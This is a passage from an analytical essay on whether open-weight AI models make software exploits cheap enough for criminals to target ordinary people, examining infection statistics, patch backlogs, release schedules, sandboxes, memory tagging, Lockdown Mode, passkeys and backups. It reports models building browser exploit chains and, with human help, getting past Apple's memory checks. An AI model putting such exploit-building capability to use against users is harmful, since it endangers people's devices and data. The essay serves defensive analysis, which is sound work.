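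That figure is uncertain. The company scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer devices but wouldn't give the exact number, so the rate is probably based on between 200 and 1,000 infections. People who suspect a problem are more likely to run a check, which would make the rate too high, but iVerify says the attackers erase their traces, which would make it too low. The company also sells protection against spyware.

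Even taken at face value, the rate of criminal infections that iVerify found is roughly a hundredth of the rate of fraud in England and Wales, where 4.5 million incidents in a year come to about 90 per 1,000 people aged 16 or over. The two rates measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to show that exploitation is not yet as common as the strong conclusion requires.

These attacks can't have started because of open-weight models. Spyware vendors and suspected state-backed groups were using DarkSword by November 2025, and the advertising operation was running by 12 May 2026, before Z.ai had released even GLM-5.2. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the operation's tools as leaked exploit kits, so someone other than the operators had already paid to develop them.

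The leak is nevertheless the best available test of the economic part of the argument. Once iPhone exploits became cheap, criminals used them on the general public, even though they could have kept sending fraudulent messages. This supports premise 1 and suggests that premise 4 holds for at least some victims. Most of the income may come from the few people with cryptocurrency on their phones. But the attackers can't tell who those people are, so a teacher who owns none could lose passwords and private photos in the same attack.

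A model that makes exploits cheap could have the same effect as a leaked exploit kit, and the effect would be likely to last longer. A leaked kit becomes less useful as people install updates, but attackers can use a model to look for new flaws.

### Who is most exposed

The iPhone attacks work on vulnerable versions of iOS, so they mostly threaten people who haven't installed an update. By December the problem was serious enough that WhatsApp announced it would require iPhone users on vulnerable versions to update (The Hacker News, *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS*, 2026). People whose phones are too old for the update can't protect themselves this way.

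Some people are late without knowing it. Bailey (2026), in *CVE-2026-125350*, points out that Chrome, like Firefox, applies a fix only when it restarts.

iVerify found 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans of company phones, about a third fewer than on consumers' devices, and credits the difference to enforced updates and other security controls. The difference might also come from who gets scanned, since worried consumers choose to run a check while a company may check everyone. Many of the infected employees were ordinary staff, not executives, which would be consistent with attackers targeting anyone who tapped an advertisement.

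Reusing a password makes a successful attack more damaging, although it doesn't make a device easier to exploit. If the teacher uses one password for email, shopping and the bank, a thief who copies it from an infected phone can try it everywhere. A thief can do the same with a password leaked from a shop's database, so people who reuse passwords are exposed to company breaches even when their own devices are fully updated.

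### Why attacks may go unreported

Suppose a criminal used GLM-5.3 in September to build an exploit and stole passwords from a few hundred people. The victims might notice money missing weeks later and assume they had typed a password into a fake website. Few would have their computers examined, and by then the evidence might be gone. A bank that refunds the money has little reason to find out how the thief got in.

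Even an expert who recovered the exploit would struggle to tell whether a model or a person wrote it, because the code can look the same. OALABS could identify the models behind the 14 company break-ins because the hacker had left working files on a server. An investigator who had only a victim's phone wouldn't have such files.

A small calculation shows when silence should count as evidence. If each victim has a chance *r* of setting off an investigation that ends in a public report, the chance of at least one report from *n* victims is

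$$1-(1-r)^n$$

The table uses one in 100,000 for *r*, which is only a guess. The first two rows use the victim counts from the earlier break-even example, for a $1,000 exploit and a $100,000 one.

| People hacked | Chance of at least one public report |
|---:|---:|
| 270 | 0.3% |
| 27,000 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

A lack of reports is therefore almost no evidence about whether small campaigns are happening, and these are the kind that cheap exploits make profitable. It is stronger evidence against very large campaigns, because a million exploited phones would probably attract attention. Even then, investigators might not be able to tell that a model had built the exploit.

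The available statistics have a similar gap, because they count zero-days and leave out attacks that turn published fixes into exploits, the task for which open-weight models have so far been most useful. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 10 November Google had fixed eight Chrome zero-days in 2026 that attackers were already using. Google fixed between eight and ten a year from 2023 to 2025, so the count shows no sign of a surge in zero-day attacks.

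Criminals also need time to adopt a new tool. About six months passed between the earliest known use of DarkSword and the first activity that Roshan and Stein attribute to the advertising operation. If the same delay follows the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the first large campaign would come around the end of February 2027. The delay could be shorter because criminals can download the model without waiting for a leak, or longer because they have to build the attack themselves, whereas the leaked kits were ready to use.

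Criminals have had a second strong model only since November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's attempt to weaken the model may not have hindered them much. Raj reports that in the company's own tests, the weakened version scored 81% on a benchmark for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, down from 90.5%.

### What would confirm or refute the argument

The clearest confirmation that attackers are using open-weight models to hack ordinary people would be a seized server containing such a model, the exploits it had built and the victims' data. Investigators seldom find such complete evidence, so they will probably have to infer this from the pattern of attacks.

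One telling sign that criminals were using AI to build exploits would be attacks on software that human experts never bothered with, such as an extension with 1,000 users or the app for a cheap camera. Leaked government spyware wouldn't explain such attacks, because governments mostly buy exploits for popular phones and browsers. Another sign would be criminals exploiting each new version of a browser within a day or two, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox in the laboratory. If criminals could rent a constantly updated browser exploit for about what the Blackhole exploit kit once cost, that would mean exploits had become cheap enough for mass use.

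The argument would look wrong if none of this had happened by the end of 2027. By then, criminals will have had GLM-5.3 for about 16 months, and Firefox will have had roughly 70 releases in that time if the recent pace continues.

AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones during 2027, so criminals should have stronger tools by then. If they still rely on leaked kits, and still use AI mainly for scams and attacks on companies, then something other than the price of exploits was probably protecting the teacher.

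WhatsApp's update requirement may provide an earlier hint, because Coruna and DarkSword should stop working on more phones as people update. If infections fall and stay low, criminals were depending on a lucky leak. If new exploits replace the old ones within weeks, criminals have found another cheap supply, and investigators will need to find out whether it comes from a model or another leak.

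## Fixing flaws sooner and getting updates to every device

The criminals who attack iPhones through advertisements depend on phones that lack Apple's latest fixes. According to premise 5, attackers will keep finding devices like these because defenders don't fix security flaws in time. But defenders use AI too, and some got the strongest models months before criminals had anything similar. How much this helps the retired teacher depends on how many flaws defenders have found, how many they have fixed, and how many of those fixes have reached people's devices.

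### Found, fixed and installed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives defenders early access to Mythos Preview. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By the end of July, they had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

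Far fewer flaws have been fixed, at least in open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the developers | 3,635 |
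| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some of those may be false alarms.

Developers had fixed 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, or about 12%. Many are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. If those 629 fixes took seven months, the other 4,458 reports would take about four more years at the same pace.

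The real backlog is probably smaller, since not every report needs a fix. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic had already explained that most developers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. That explanation is weaker now. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found only 15 new fixes in Anthropic's public ledger between early September and early November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. The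 ledger probably understates the fixes, because it marks only 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's headline figure is 629. By either count, Anthropic is finding flaws much faster than developers are fixing them.

Mozilla has done far better with its own code. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

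Mozilla also learned from the model's failures. It had earlier redesigned part of the browser to block one type of sandbox escape, and its records showed that the model tried this type many times without success.

Google is also fixing flaws faster. *Stronger with every update* (Google, 2026) says that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. Google's AI system found one flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker read local files.

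Z.ai's ledger of 2,436 flaws includes some in parts of Linux, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). As of 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 secret while developers worked on fixes, by Noze's count. Less than two weeks later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so attackers could start using the same model to look for the same flaws.

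A fix in the developers' code doesn't protect a device until the device installs it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a component that billions of devices use to check that they have connected to the right website. An attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The developers of wolfSSL have fixed it, but a home camera with an old copy stays vulnerable until its maker releases an update with the new version and the camera installs it. Anthropic counts such a flaw as fixed, but warns that the fix may not be widely installed.

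In an April post quoted by Willison (2026), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". This is plausible for a browser whose maker can fix hundreds of flaws in a month and send the fixes to most users automatically, but much less plausible for a home camera.

### Who gains and who loses from a published fix

A published fix protects people who install it, but attackers can also learn from it how to harm people who haven't. Whether it prevents more attacks than it causes depends on how many people install it in time.

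Suppose criminals have a chance *b* of exploiting a flaw if nobody publishes a fix, and a higher chance *c* if someone does. If a share *a* of users install the fix before an exploit arrives, publishing it reduces the expected number of victims when

$$(1-a)\,c < b$$

When *b* is 5% and *c* is 20%, for example, publishing the fix reduces the number of victims only if more than 75% of users install it in time. A browser that updates itself might reach that share, but a home router probably wouldn't. As models get better at finding flaws without a fix to guide them, *b* rises and the case for publishing gets stronger. If *b* were 15%, publishing would reduce the number of victims as long as more than 25% of users installed the fix in time.

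In every version of this example, publishing the fix raises the risk to the teacher with an unsupported phone from *b* to *c*, because the phone never gets the fix.

So far, both chances seem low for most flaws. VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly listed vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of attackers exploiting only two, or 0.45%. This is some evidence that the surge in fixes hasn't caused a surge in attacks, though VulnCheck can count only attacks that someone noticed.

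### Keeping fixes secret until the release

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a fix private until users can install it. Mozilla already keeps its bug reports private until then, and hiding the changed code as well would stop attackers from using it to find the flaw before users can update.

This is a drawback for open-source projects, because outsiders can't test or review code they can't see. Several other browsers use Chrome's code, and their makers need each fix in time to prepare their own updates.

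Releasing an update also ends the secrecy, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the compiled program to find the flaw, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. Ament and colleagues expect open-weight models to get better at this too, although they haven't tested it. So hiding the source code protects people who install an update immediately but does little for someone who waits three weeks.

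They also advise against publishing fixes together when an attacker could chain the flaws. Like Mozilla's plan to stagger its fixes, this makes users wait longer for fixes that are already finished.

### Weekly releases and two-day exploits

Until May 2026, Firefox had a major release every four weeks and one scheduled smaller release in between. Meehan (2026) explained in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that finished fixes sometimes waited weeks to reach users. Mozilla therefore scheduled a smaller release for every week without a major one, though it can skip a week if nothing is ready or testing reveals problems.

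From September, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox every two weeks. Its *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) predicted fewer small releases between major versions, but the six versions that GLM-5.3 attacked that autumn came out about a week apart.

Chrome has been moving in the same direction for longer. BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security* reports that Chrome's patch gap fell from about 35 days to 15 when Google began releasing security updates every two weeks. Google expected the later move to weekly updates to deliver fixes another 3.5 days sooner on average. Google is now trying out two security releases a week.

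The 3.5 days follow from simple arithmetic. If fixes are finished at random times and each goes into the next release, the average wait is half the time between releases, which is seven days with releases every two weeks and 3.5 with weekly ones. An attacker also needs time to build an exploit. If *T* is the time between releases and *d* is the time needed for the exploit, then for each fix the exploit is ready before the release for an average of

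$$\frac{(T-d)^2}{2T}$$

provided *d* is shorter than *T*. GLM-5.3 took between 12 and 48 hours, which gives these averages:

| Time between releases | Average exposure with a 12-hour exploit | Average exposure with a 48-hour exploit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two weeks | 6.5 days | 5.1 days |
| One week | 3.0 days | 1.8 days |
| Half a week | 1.3 days | 0.3 days |
| One day | 3 hours | none |

Weekly releases are therefore too slow to beat a model that works this fast. Two releases a week would remove more than half of the remaining exposure, and daily releases would remove nearly all of it.

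The table is based on the assumption that every fix is ready for the next release, which is optimistic for defenders. The Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study took a median of 19 days to reach users, though that was before the weekly schedule. Fixes in Chrome's main code normally take weeks to reach the version most people use, so Google adds fixes for serious flaws directly to the current version. It says these flaws take one or two days to confirm and fix, including testing and releasing the fix.

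Faster releases also leave less time to find mistakes. After a Firefox release, support questions rise by an average of 30% for ten days. People often report crashes, lost data or buttons that have moved. With a major version every two weeks, the volunteers who answer these questions get about four quiet days before the next release. Mozilla warned of burnout among its contributors when it announced the new schedule.

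### Waiting for the restart

Even a quickly released update doesn't protect users until they restart the browser. Google says the wait for a restart can add significantly to the risk, since the steps before it take only a day or two. Someone who leaves the browser open for three weeks gains almost nothing if Google releases updates twice a week instead of once.

Browser makers could force a restart, but the user might lose a half-written form or be interrupted in a video call. Google lets company administrators set Chrome to show increasingly insistent reminders and then restart by itself. For everyone else, Google looks for moments when a restart does no harm. On a Mac, Chrome often keeps running after the user has closed every window, so since version 150 it has used that moment to restart and apply any waiting update.

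Google is also working on *dynamic patching*, which would replace Chrome's background processes one at a time while the browser stays open. If it works as planned, most updates won't need a full restart. That would probably help the teacher more than a third weekly release, because restarting is the only step that depends on the teacher.

### How long other devices wait

Windows gets most of its security fixes once a month. On company computers managed through Microsoft's Autopatch service, Anthropic says an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and those that still need to restart are forced to do so on day 11. Anthropic considers this fast. Home computers have no administrator to check that updates are arriving, and a laptop that is switched off for a month installs no updates during that time.

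Apple makes both the iPhone and its software, so a fix doesn't have to pass through another company. But in 2022 Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told a customer by email that phones set to update automatically normally get a new version one to four weeks after its release. Apple first waits for reports from people who install it by hand. It has since added a way to send small security fixes between full updates.

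Many people take longer than that to update. In January 2025, four months after iOS 18 came out, Apple found that 68% of iPhones were running it. The others may still have had some security fixes, because Apple sometimes patches older versions too.

Installing another browser on an iPhone doesn't usually solve the problem. Google's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* explains that Chrome on an iPhone uses Apple's browser engine, so most fixes for it come through iOS updates. On an old Android phone, by contrast, Chrome can keep updating through the app store for years after the phone's maker stops supporting the rest of the software.

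Fixes for Android itself go through more steps. Google sends them to the phone makers, who adapt them to each model and test them, and in some countries the mobile network tests them again. *Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) studied this process in the United States from 2015 to 2019. Makers and networks took a median of 24 days to release a security update, and phones took a median of another 11 days to install it. Makers may have become faster since then. If the delays are still similar, an attacker who needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit would have about a month to use it.

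Home routers are the slowest devices to get updates. In 2020 the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE examined 127 models from seven makers and found that 46 had received no security update in the previous year. Even when a maker publishes a fix, the owner of an older router may have to log in to the device and install it, and most people never think to. These routers go unpatched for so long that it hardly matters whether an attacker needs two days or two months to build an exploit.

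### Devices that get no more fixes

Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025, when roughly two in five Windows computers still ran it. Many of those computers can't officially move to Windows 11, which requires a newer processor and a security chip. Microsoft offered consumers one more year of Windows 10 security updates, which ended on 13 October 2026.

Businesses can pay for Windows 10 fixes until October 2028, but home users like the teacher can't get them. Attackers can study those fixes to find flaws that remain on home computers. Windows 10 also shares much of its code with Windows 11, so a fix for the newer system may reveal a flaw in the older one. The browser on a Windows 10 computer can still be up to date, which blocks many attacks from web pages. But an attacker who gets code running on the computer can use a flaw in Windows to take full control of it, as Mythos Preview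 did in Anthropic's tests.

Since June 2025, European Union ecodesign rules meant to make phones last longer have required makers of smartphones and tablets to keep operating system updates available for free for at least five years after they stop selling a model. Counting from the end of sales helps people who buy cheap phones late, because even someone who buys a model on its last day of sale gets at least five years of updates.

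The rule covers makers "if they provide" such updates. A maker could argue that it doesn't have to provide any, and that the rule only requires those it does provide to be free and available to every owner. The rule also doesn't help older phones that went off sale before it took effect, which probably include the teacher's.

### Updates that break things or carry malicious code

Some people put off updates for good reasons. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers, most of them in companies. A *staged rollout*, which sends an update to a small share of users first and stops if their computers crash, would have limited the damage. Firefox uses staged rollouts for its weekly releases, though the last users to get each update wait longer for its security fixes.

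AI may make faulty fixes more common. Google has models write a candidate fix for most of Chrome's security flaws, but other agents criticise the fixes and a developer reviews them before they are added to Chrome. The Hacker News cites research by Veracode, a company that tests code, in which AI introduced a security risk in roughly 44% of coding tasks. Those tasks weren't specifically security fixes, but the finding is a reason for a volunteer with 50 AI-written fixes to check each one before releasing it.

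Attackers can also use the update system itself to spread malicious code. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven and published a malicious version of its Chrome extension, which had about 400,000 users. Browsers installed it automatically. Turning off automatic updates, which usually makes people less safe, would have protected them from this attack.

The usual advice for avoiding malicious updates is to wait a few days before installing anything, which works only because other people install sooner and discover the problem first. If everyone waited a week, some malicious updates would go unnoticed for a week longer. Waiting also leaves known flaws open while attackers can exploit them.

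A short delay in installing updates may be reasonable for a small extension, especially if the new version contains no security fix. An attacker who takes over one developer account could use it to send out a malicious update. Delay is a bad idea for a browser or a phone's operating system, because attackers are much more eager to exploit these and their makers test and guard updates more carefully. In the Cyberhaven case, automatic updates also helped end the attack, because the company could send out a clean version within about a day.

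Most people have probably experienced faulty updates more often than hacks they knew about, so someone who has lost data to an update may find this argument unconvincing. But a backup can undo the damage from most faulty updates, and it can't undo the theft of private messages.

### What a person can do

The most useful step is to turn on automatic updates for the operating system, the browser and all apps. Google can't see every attack, and it advises installing every Chrome update as soon as it appears, even without reports that criminals are using the flaws it fixes.

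Automatic updates still leave two delays that the owner can shorten. On a computer, a browser update waits for the browser to restart, and closing and reopening it every day cuts that wait from weeks to hours. An iPhone may take one to four weeks to install an update automatically, and checking for updates by hand can avoid that delay. The check takes a minute and is worth doing when the news reports an attack on iPhones.

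Old devices cost more to deal with. Before buying a device, it is best to look up when the maker's support ends, because a cheap phone with one year of updates left may be worse value than a more expensive one with six. Someone with an unsupported Windows 10 computer can upgrade it if the hardware allows, or install a free operating system such as Linux. Internet providers sometimes replace old routers for free. If the teacher can afford to replace only one device, it should probably be the phone, which holds the messages, photos and bank app.

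These steps protect against exploits for flaws that the maker has already fixed. Such exploits appear to account for most of the iPhone attacks through advertisements. The steps wouldn't have prevented GLM-5.3's attacks on up-to-date versions of Firefox. Only the browser's maker can shorten the time users are exposed to attacks like those, by releasing fixes sooner.

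## Security defaults and device hardening

Faster security updates don't help someone whose phone no longer receives them. But premise 5, that defences don't close the openings in time, leaves out defences that work while a flaw is still open. Some make the flaw harder to exploit, and others make a stolen file or password less useful. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models create a need for new *defence in depth*, meaning several barriers placed one behind another.

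The earlier break-even example shows how much such barriers could matter. Updates reduce *v*, the share of visitors with the vulnerable version, while other defences reduce *s*, the exploit's success rate, or *y*, the income from each compromised person. If it costs *t* to bring in each visitor, the attacker loses money on all of them when

$$s < \frac{t}{v \cdot y}$$

With the earlier figures of two cents, 3% and $5, the threshold is about 13%. The example assumed that the exploit worked half the time. A defence that stopped three quarters of the otherwise successful attacks would cut that rate to 12.5% and make the business unprofitable, even if the exploit were free and nobody ever fixed the flaw.

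### Sandboxes

Every major browser and phone has a sandbox that is on by default. Firefox also runs each website in its own process, so an exploit on one page can't directly read a bank page open in another tab.

*ExploitGym* (2026) measured how much standard defences like these hinder AI models. With the defences off and two hours for each attempt, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the test's vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. With the defences on, success rates fell substantially but not to zero. The defences also become less effective as models improve. Early in 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude couldn't yet build exploit chains that escape a browser's sandbox, but by autumn GLM-5.3 was building them.

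Browser sandboxes have gaps because the process inside still has to send requests to the rest of the browser. In one case Mozilla published, a hijacked web page process could send any image to Firefox's main process to be set as desktop wallpaper. The main process would then decode the image outside the sandbox, where a flaw in the decoder could give the attacker control. An AI model found this gap by working out which data the main process shouldn't trust, a kind of reasoning that older automated tools can't easily do.

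An extra barrier also makes an attack less reliable. If a chain needs three exploits and each works 80% of the time, the chain works about half the time. But a sandbox doesn't protect anything the attacker can reach from inside it, such as a password typed into the hijacked page. Many desktop programs have a weak sandbox or none.

### Preventing and catching memory errors

Many serious exploits depend on memory errors, such as a program writing past the end of the memory it reserved or using memory after releasing it. Most of today's browsers and operating systems are written in C and C++, which don't check for these mistakes. *Memory-safe languages* such as Rust and Swift prevent most of them automatically.

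Android is the best evidence that memory-safe languages reduce memory errors. Google reported in 2025 that these errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20%. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Google reasoned that code gets safer with age because people gradually find and fix its flaws.

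AI models weaken that reasoning. The flaws Mozilla published include one that had been in Firefox for 15 years and another for 20. Defenders can use the same models to clean up old code faster, but the retired teacher's unsupported phone will keep its old code for as long as it works. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, such as failing to check whether someone has logged in.

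Hardware can catch memory errors without anyone rewriting the code. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a system in which the phone gives each small piece of memory a secret tag, and the chip checks that a program presents the matching tag whenever it uses that memory. If an exploit tries to write past the end of one piece into the next, the tags differ, so the chip blocks the write and the phone can shut down the app. The phone also changes the tag when it reuses memory, which stops an exploit from using an old reference to it.

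The chip designer Arm developed the underlying method, which has 16 possible tags. An exploit that had to guess the tag would succeed about one time in 16 and usually crash the app. In the break-even example, that would cut *s* from 50% to about 3%, far below the 13% the attacker needs, and the crashes might alert the software's maker. Attackers will try to learn the tag instead of guessing it. Researchers have done this on Google's Pixel phones, and Apple says it designed its chips to prevent it.

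Apple's attack team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones. It failed with all of them, even after swapping in new flaws. This was Apple's test of its own product. An outside security company, Calif, got past the same protection on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Its researchers found the flaws on 25 April 2026 and had a working exploit by 1 May.

Mythos Preview found those flaws quickly because they resembled known ones, but Calif says human experts still had to help it get past the memory checks. The exploit also requires access to an ordinary account on the Mac, which a criminal would first have to get some other way. This suggests that the checks make exploits considerably harder for a model to build alone, but that a skilled team with a strong model can get past them in about a week.

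The protection is always on in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, where it covers the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes. Other developers have to turn it on for their own apps. Older iPhones have some of Apple's software protections, but their chips can't check the tags.

When Apple introduced the tag checks in September 2025, it wrote that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone had ever succeeded. A few months later, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), criminals were using the Coruna exploit kit on many fake finance websites. The kit works on versions of iOS from 2019 to 2023. The iPhone 17 came with a newer version, so none of the phones the kit can attack have the tag checks.

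### Lockdown Mode and Advanced Protection

Apple and Google also offer strict modes, which turn off features that attackers often exploit. Apple's Lockdown Mode blocks most types of message attachment, disables some complex web technologies and stops the phone from joining insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically. It is free, but the owner has to switch it on, and some websites then stop working properly.

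Lockdown Mode has a very good record. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) reports that Apple knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device in this mode, and that Amnesty International's security lab hadn't seen one either. Citizen Lab has confirmed at least two cases in which the mode blocked such spyware. These statements date from March. In August, Apple warned an unusually large number of people that spyware might have targeted them, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware*. A warning doesn't mean the attack worked, but it is a reason not to assume that the March statement still holds.

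Lockdown Mode has also protected people from criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Coruna stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode or the user is browsing privately. Private browsing mostly hides browsing history from other people who use the device, so the kit's makers may have been avoiding cautious users who might notice an attack. If millions of ordinary people switched on Lockdown Mode, criminals would have more reason to try to defeat it, but they would still have fewer features to exploit.

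Lockdown Mode is one of the few defences available to someone with an unsupported iPhone, and Google recommends it for people who can't update. But it requires iOS 16, so it doesn't work on an iPhone 7 or older.

Android's equivalent, Advanced Protection, arrived with Android 16 in 2025 and is also optional. The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) says it blocks apps from unknown sources and restricts data connections over USB. In a test version of Android 17, the mode also stopped certain apps from using accessibility services, which let an app read the screen and press buttons for people who have difficulty doing so. Criminals use the same services to operate a victim's bank app. The mode therefore hinders attacks that rely on deception as well as those that exploit software flaws, though it doesn't stop someone from sending money to a fraudster.

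The latest version of Android's security features also includes an automatic restart for phones that have stayed locked for a long time (Bayton, 2026). After a restart, most of the phone's data stays encrypted until someone enters the passcode. The restart helps against a thief, but does little against an attack through a web page while the owner is using the phone.

### Passkeys and copied sessions

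An attacker who gets past these barriers still has to use what they steal. A *passkey* replaces a password with two linked cryptographic keys. The website has the public key, and the private key stays on the person's device or in a password manager. To sign someone in, the website sends a random number, which the device signs with the private key after the owner enters a PIN or uses a fingerprint. The website checks the signature with the public key.

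Passkeys protect people well against phishing and company breaches, because a device won't use a bank's passkey on a fake bank site, and a thief who steals the bank's database gets only public keys. Google has offered passkeys as the default way to sign in to personal accounts since 2023, and Microsoft has created new accounts without passwords by default since 2025. But many other websites don't support passkeys, and those that do often still accept a password, which a thief can use.

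A passkey also doesn't protect an open session, because anyone who copies the login cookie may be able to use the account. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* notes that this theft happens after login, so it bypasses two-factor checks, and that the stolen cookie keeps working even after the victim removes the malware.

Google tries to limit cookie theft by tying each session to one device. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) explain that Chrome creates a private key inside a security chip, and the key can't be copied out. The website issues cookies that expire quickly, and Chrome must prove it has the key to get a new one. A thief who copies a cookie can use it only until it expires. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft but give no figure, so it is hard to judge how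 much this raises attackers' costs.

Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) says that DBSC has been on by default since May for Google's business customers on Windows, and that it is also available to people with personal Google accounts. Users don't have to set anything up. Other websites have to add support themselves, and an attacker who controls the victim's computer can still use the open session from there. Google built DBSC into Chrome, so it would not protect the teacher in Firefox, the browser that GLM-5.3 broke into.

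### Payment delays

A delay before money leaves an account gives the victim and the bank time to notice a theft. Suppose victims take *m* days on average to notice and are equally likely to do so at any moment. The share who notice within a delay of *d* days is then

$$1-e^{-d/m}$$

If *m* is three days, a one-day delay catches 28% of thefts and a three-day delay catches 63%. An immediate alert to the owner could raise these shares a lot, unless it goes to the hacked phone, where the thief can delete it. A confirmation code sent to that phone has the same weakness.

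Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have good reason to suspect fraud. The delay isn't a general default because delaying every payment would be a nuisance for people paying rent or buying a car. It also depends on a bank, so it doesn't protect a cryptocurrency wallet that the victim controls directly.

### Backups and what to keep off the phone

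A backup protects against ransomware only if the attacker can't reach it. Ransomware can encrypt a drive that is always plugged in. It can also damage a folder that syncs with the cloud, because the service may copy the encrypted files over the good ones. Many cloud services keep older versions for about a month, so the owner can restore them if they act in time. A drive that is unplugged between backups is safer, but people forget to use it.

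Phones usually offer cloud backup during setup. Apple includes only five gigabytes of free storage, which isn't enough for most photo collections, so a full backup usually requires a small monthly fee. A backup also gives a thief another copy to steal by breaking into the cloud account.

Keeping less on the device limits what a thief can threaten to publish, which backups can't do. The financial theft program that criminals delivered with Coruna shows what is worth removing first. It searched the iPhone's notes for the words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet and for phrases such as "backup phrase" and "bank account". It could also read QR codes in saved pictures. Keeping the recovery words on paper instead would have made this kind of theft much harder, although the program also tried to steal from wallet apps directly.

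Private messages are harder to deal with. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp can delete them automatically after a set time, but the setting is normally off, and the other person may have saved a copy. Many people also want to keep old messages and photos, and deleting the ones they value isn't worth it to prevent a theft that may never happen.

### Defaults or advice

Most optional measures take some of the user's time, and following security advice already takes a lot of it. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley argued that people who ignore this advice are usually rational, because everyone who follows it spends time on it but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Herley valued people's time at twice the US minimum wage, so an hour from each of America's 180 million internet users was worth $2.6 billion. At that rate, if each user spent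 one minute a day checking web addresses, the total cost would be $15.9 billion a year.

If a share *p* of people become victims each year and each loses *H* hours, then advice that prevents all the harm saves more time than it takes only if it takes less than this many seconds a day:

$$\frac{3600\,p\,H}{365}$$

In Herley's example, 1% of people become victims each year, and each spends ten hours sorting out the problem. Security advice then saves time overall only if following it takes each person less than about one second a day.

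Cheap exploits raise *p*, the yearly chance of becoming a victim, so they should make more advice worth following. iVerify's scans of consumers' devices found about one criminal infection per 1,250 scans. If we use that as a rough estimate of the yearly rate, and count the harm to each victim as 100 hours to include lost money and distress, advice is worth following only if it takes less than about 0.8 seconds a day. If attacks became ten times as common, the limit would be about eight seconds.

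Changing a setting that takes five minutes and lasts five years works out to 0.16 seconds a day, so it is worthwhile even at today's rate of attacks. Restarting the browser every day might take ten seconds, which would be too much for the average person even if attacks rose tenfold. It makes more sense for someone with cryptocurrency on the computer, and it takes no extra time if they already shut the computer down every night.

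Defaults can fail the same test. If Lockdown Mode were on for everyone and broken websites wasted one minute of each person's week, it would take about nine seconds a day. Apple's memory checks need no attention from users. Cheap exploits therefore strengthen the case most for defaults that users don't notice, and also for settings that they change once. They strengthen it less for advice that relies on daily vigilance, and vigilance is harder anyway when an attack doesn't need the victim to make a mistake.

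Herley's calculation leaves out harm to other people. If criminals use the teacher's router to attack a hospital, the teacher may never notice and has little reason to spend even five minutes preventing it. The router's maker also has little reason to prevent it, unless customers or the law demand it.

### What the law requires of manufacturers

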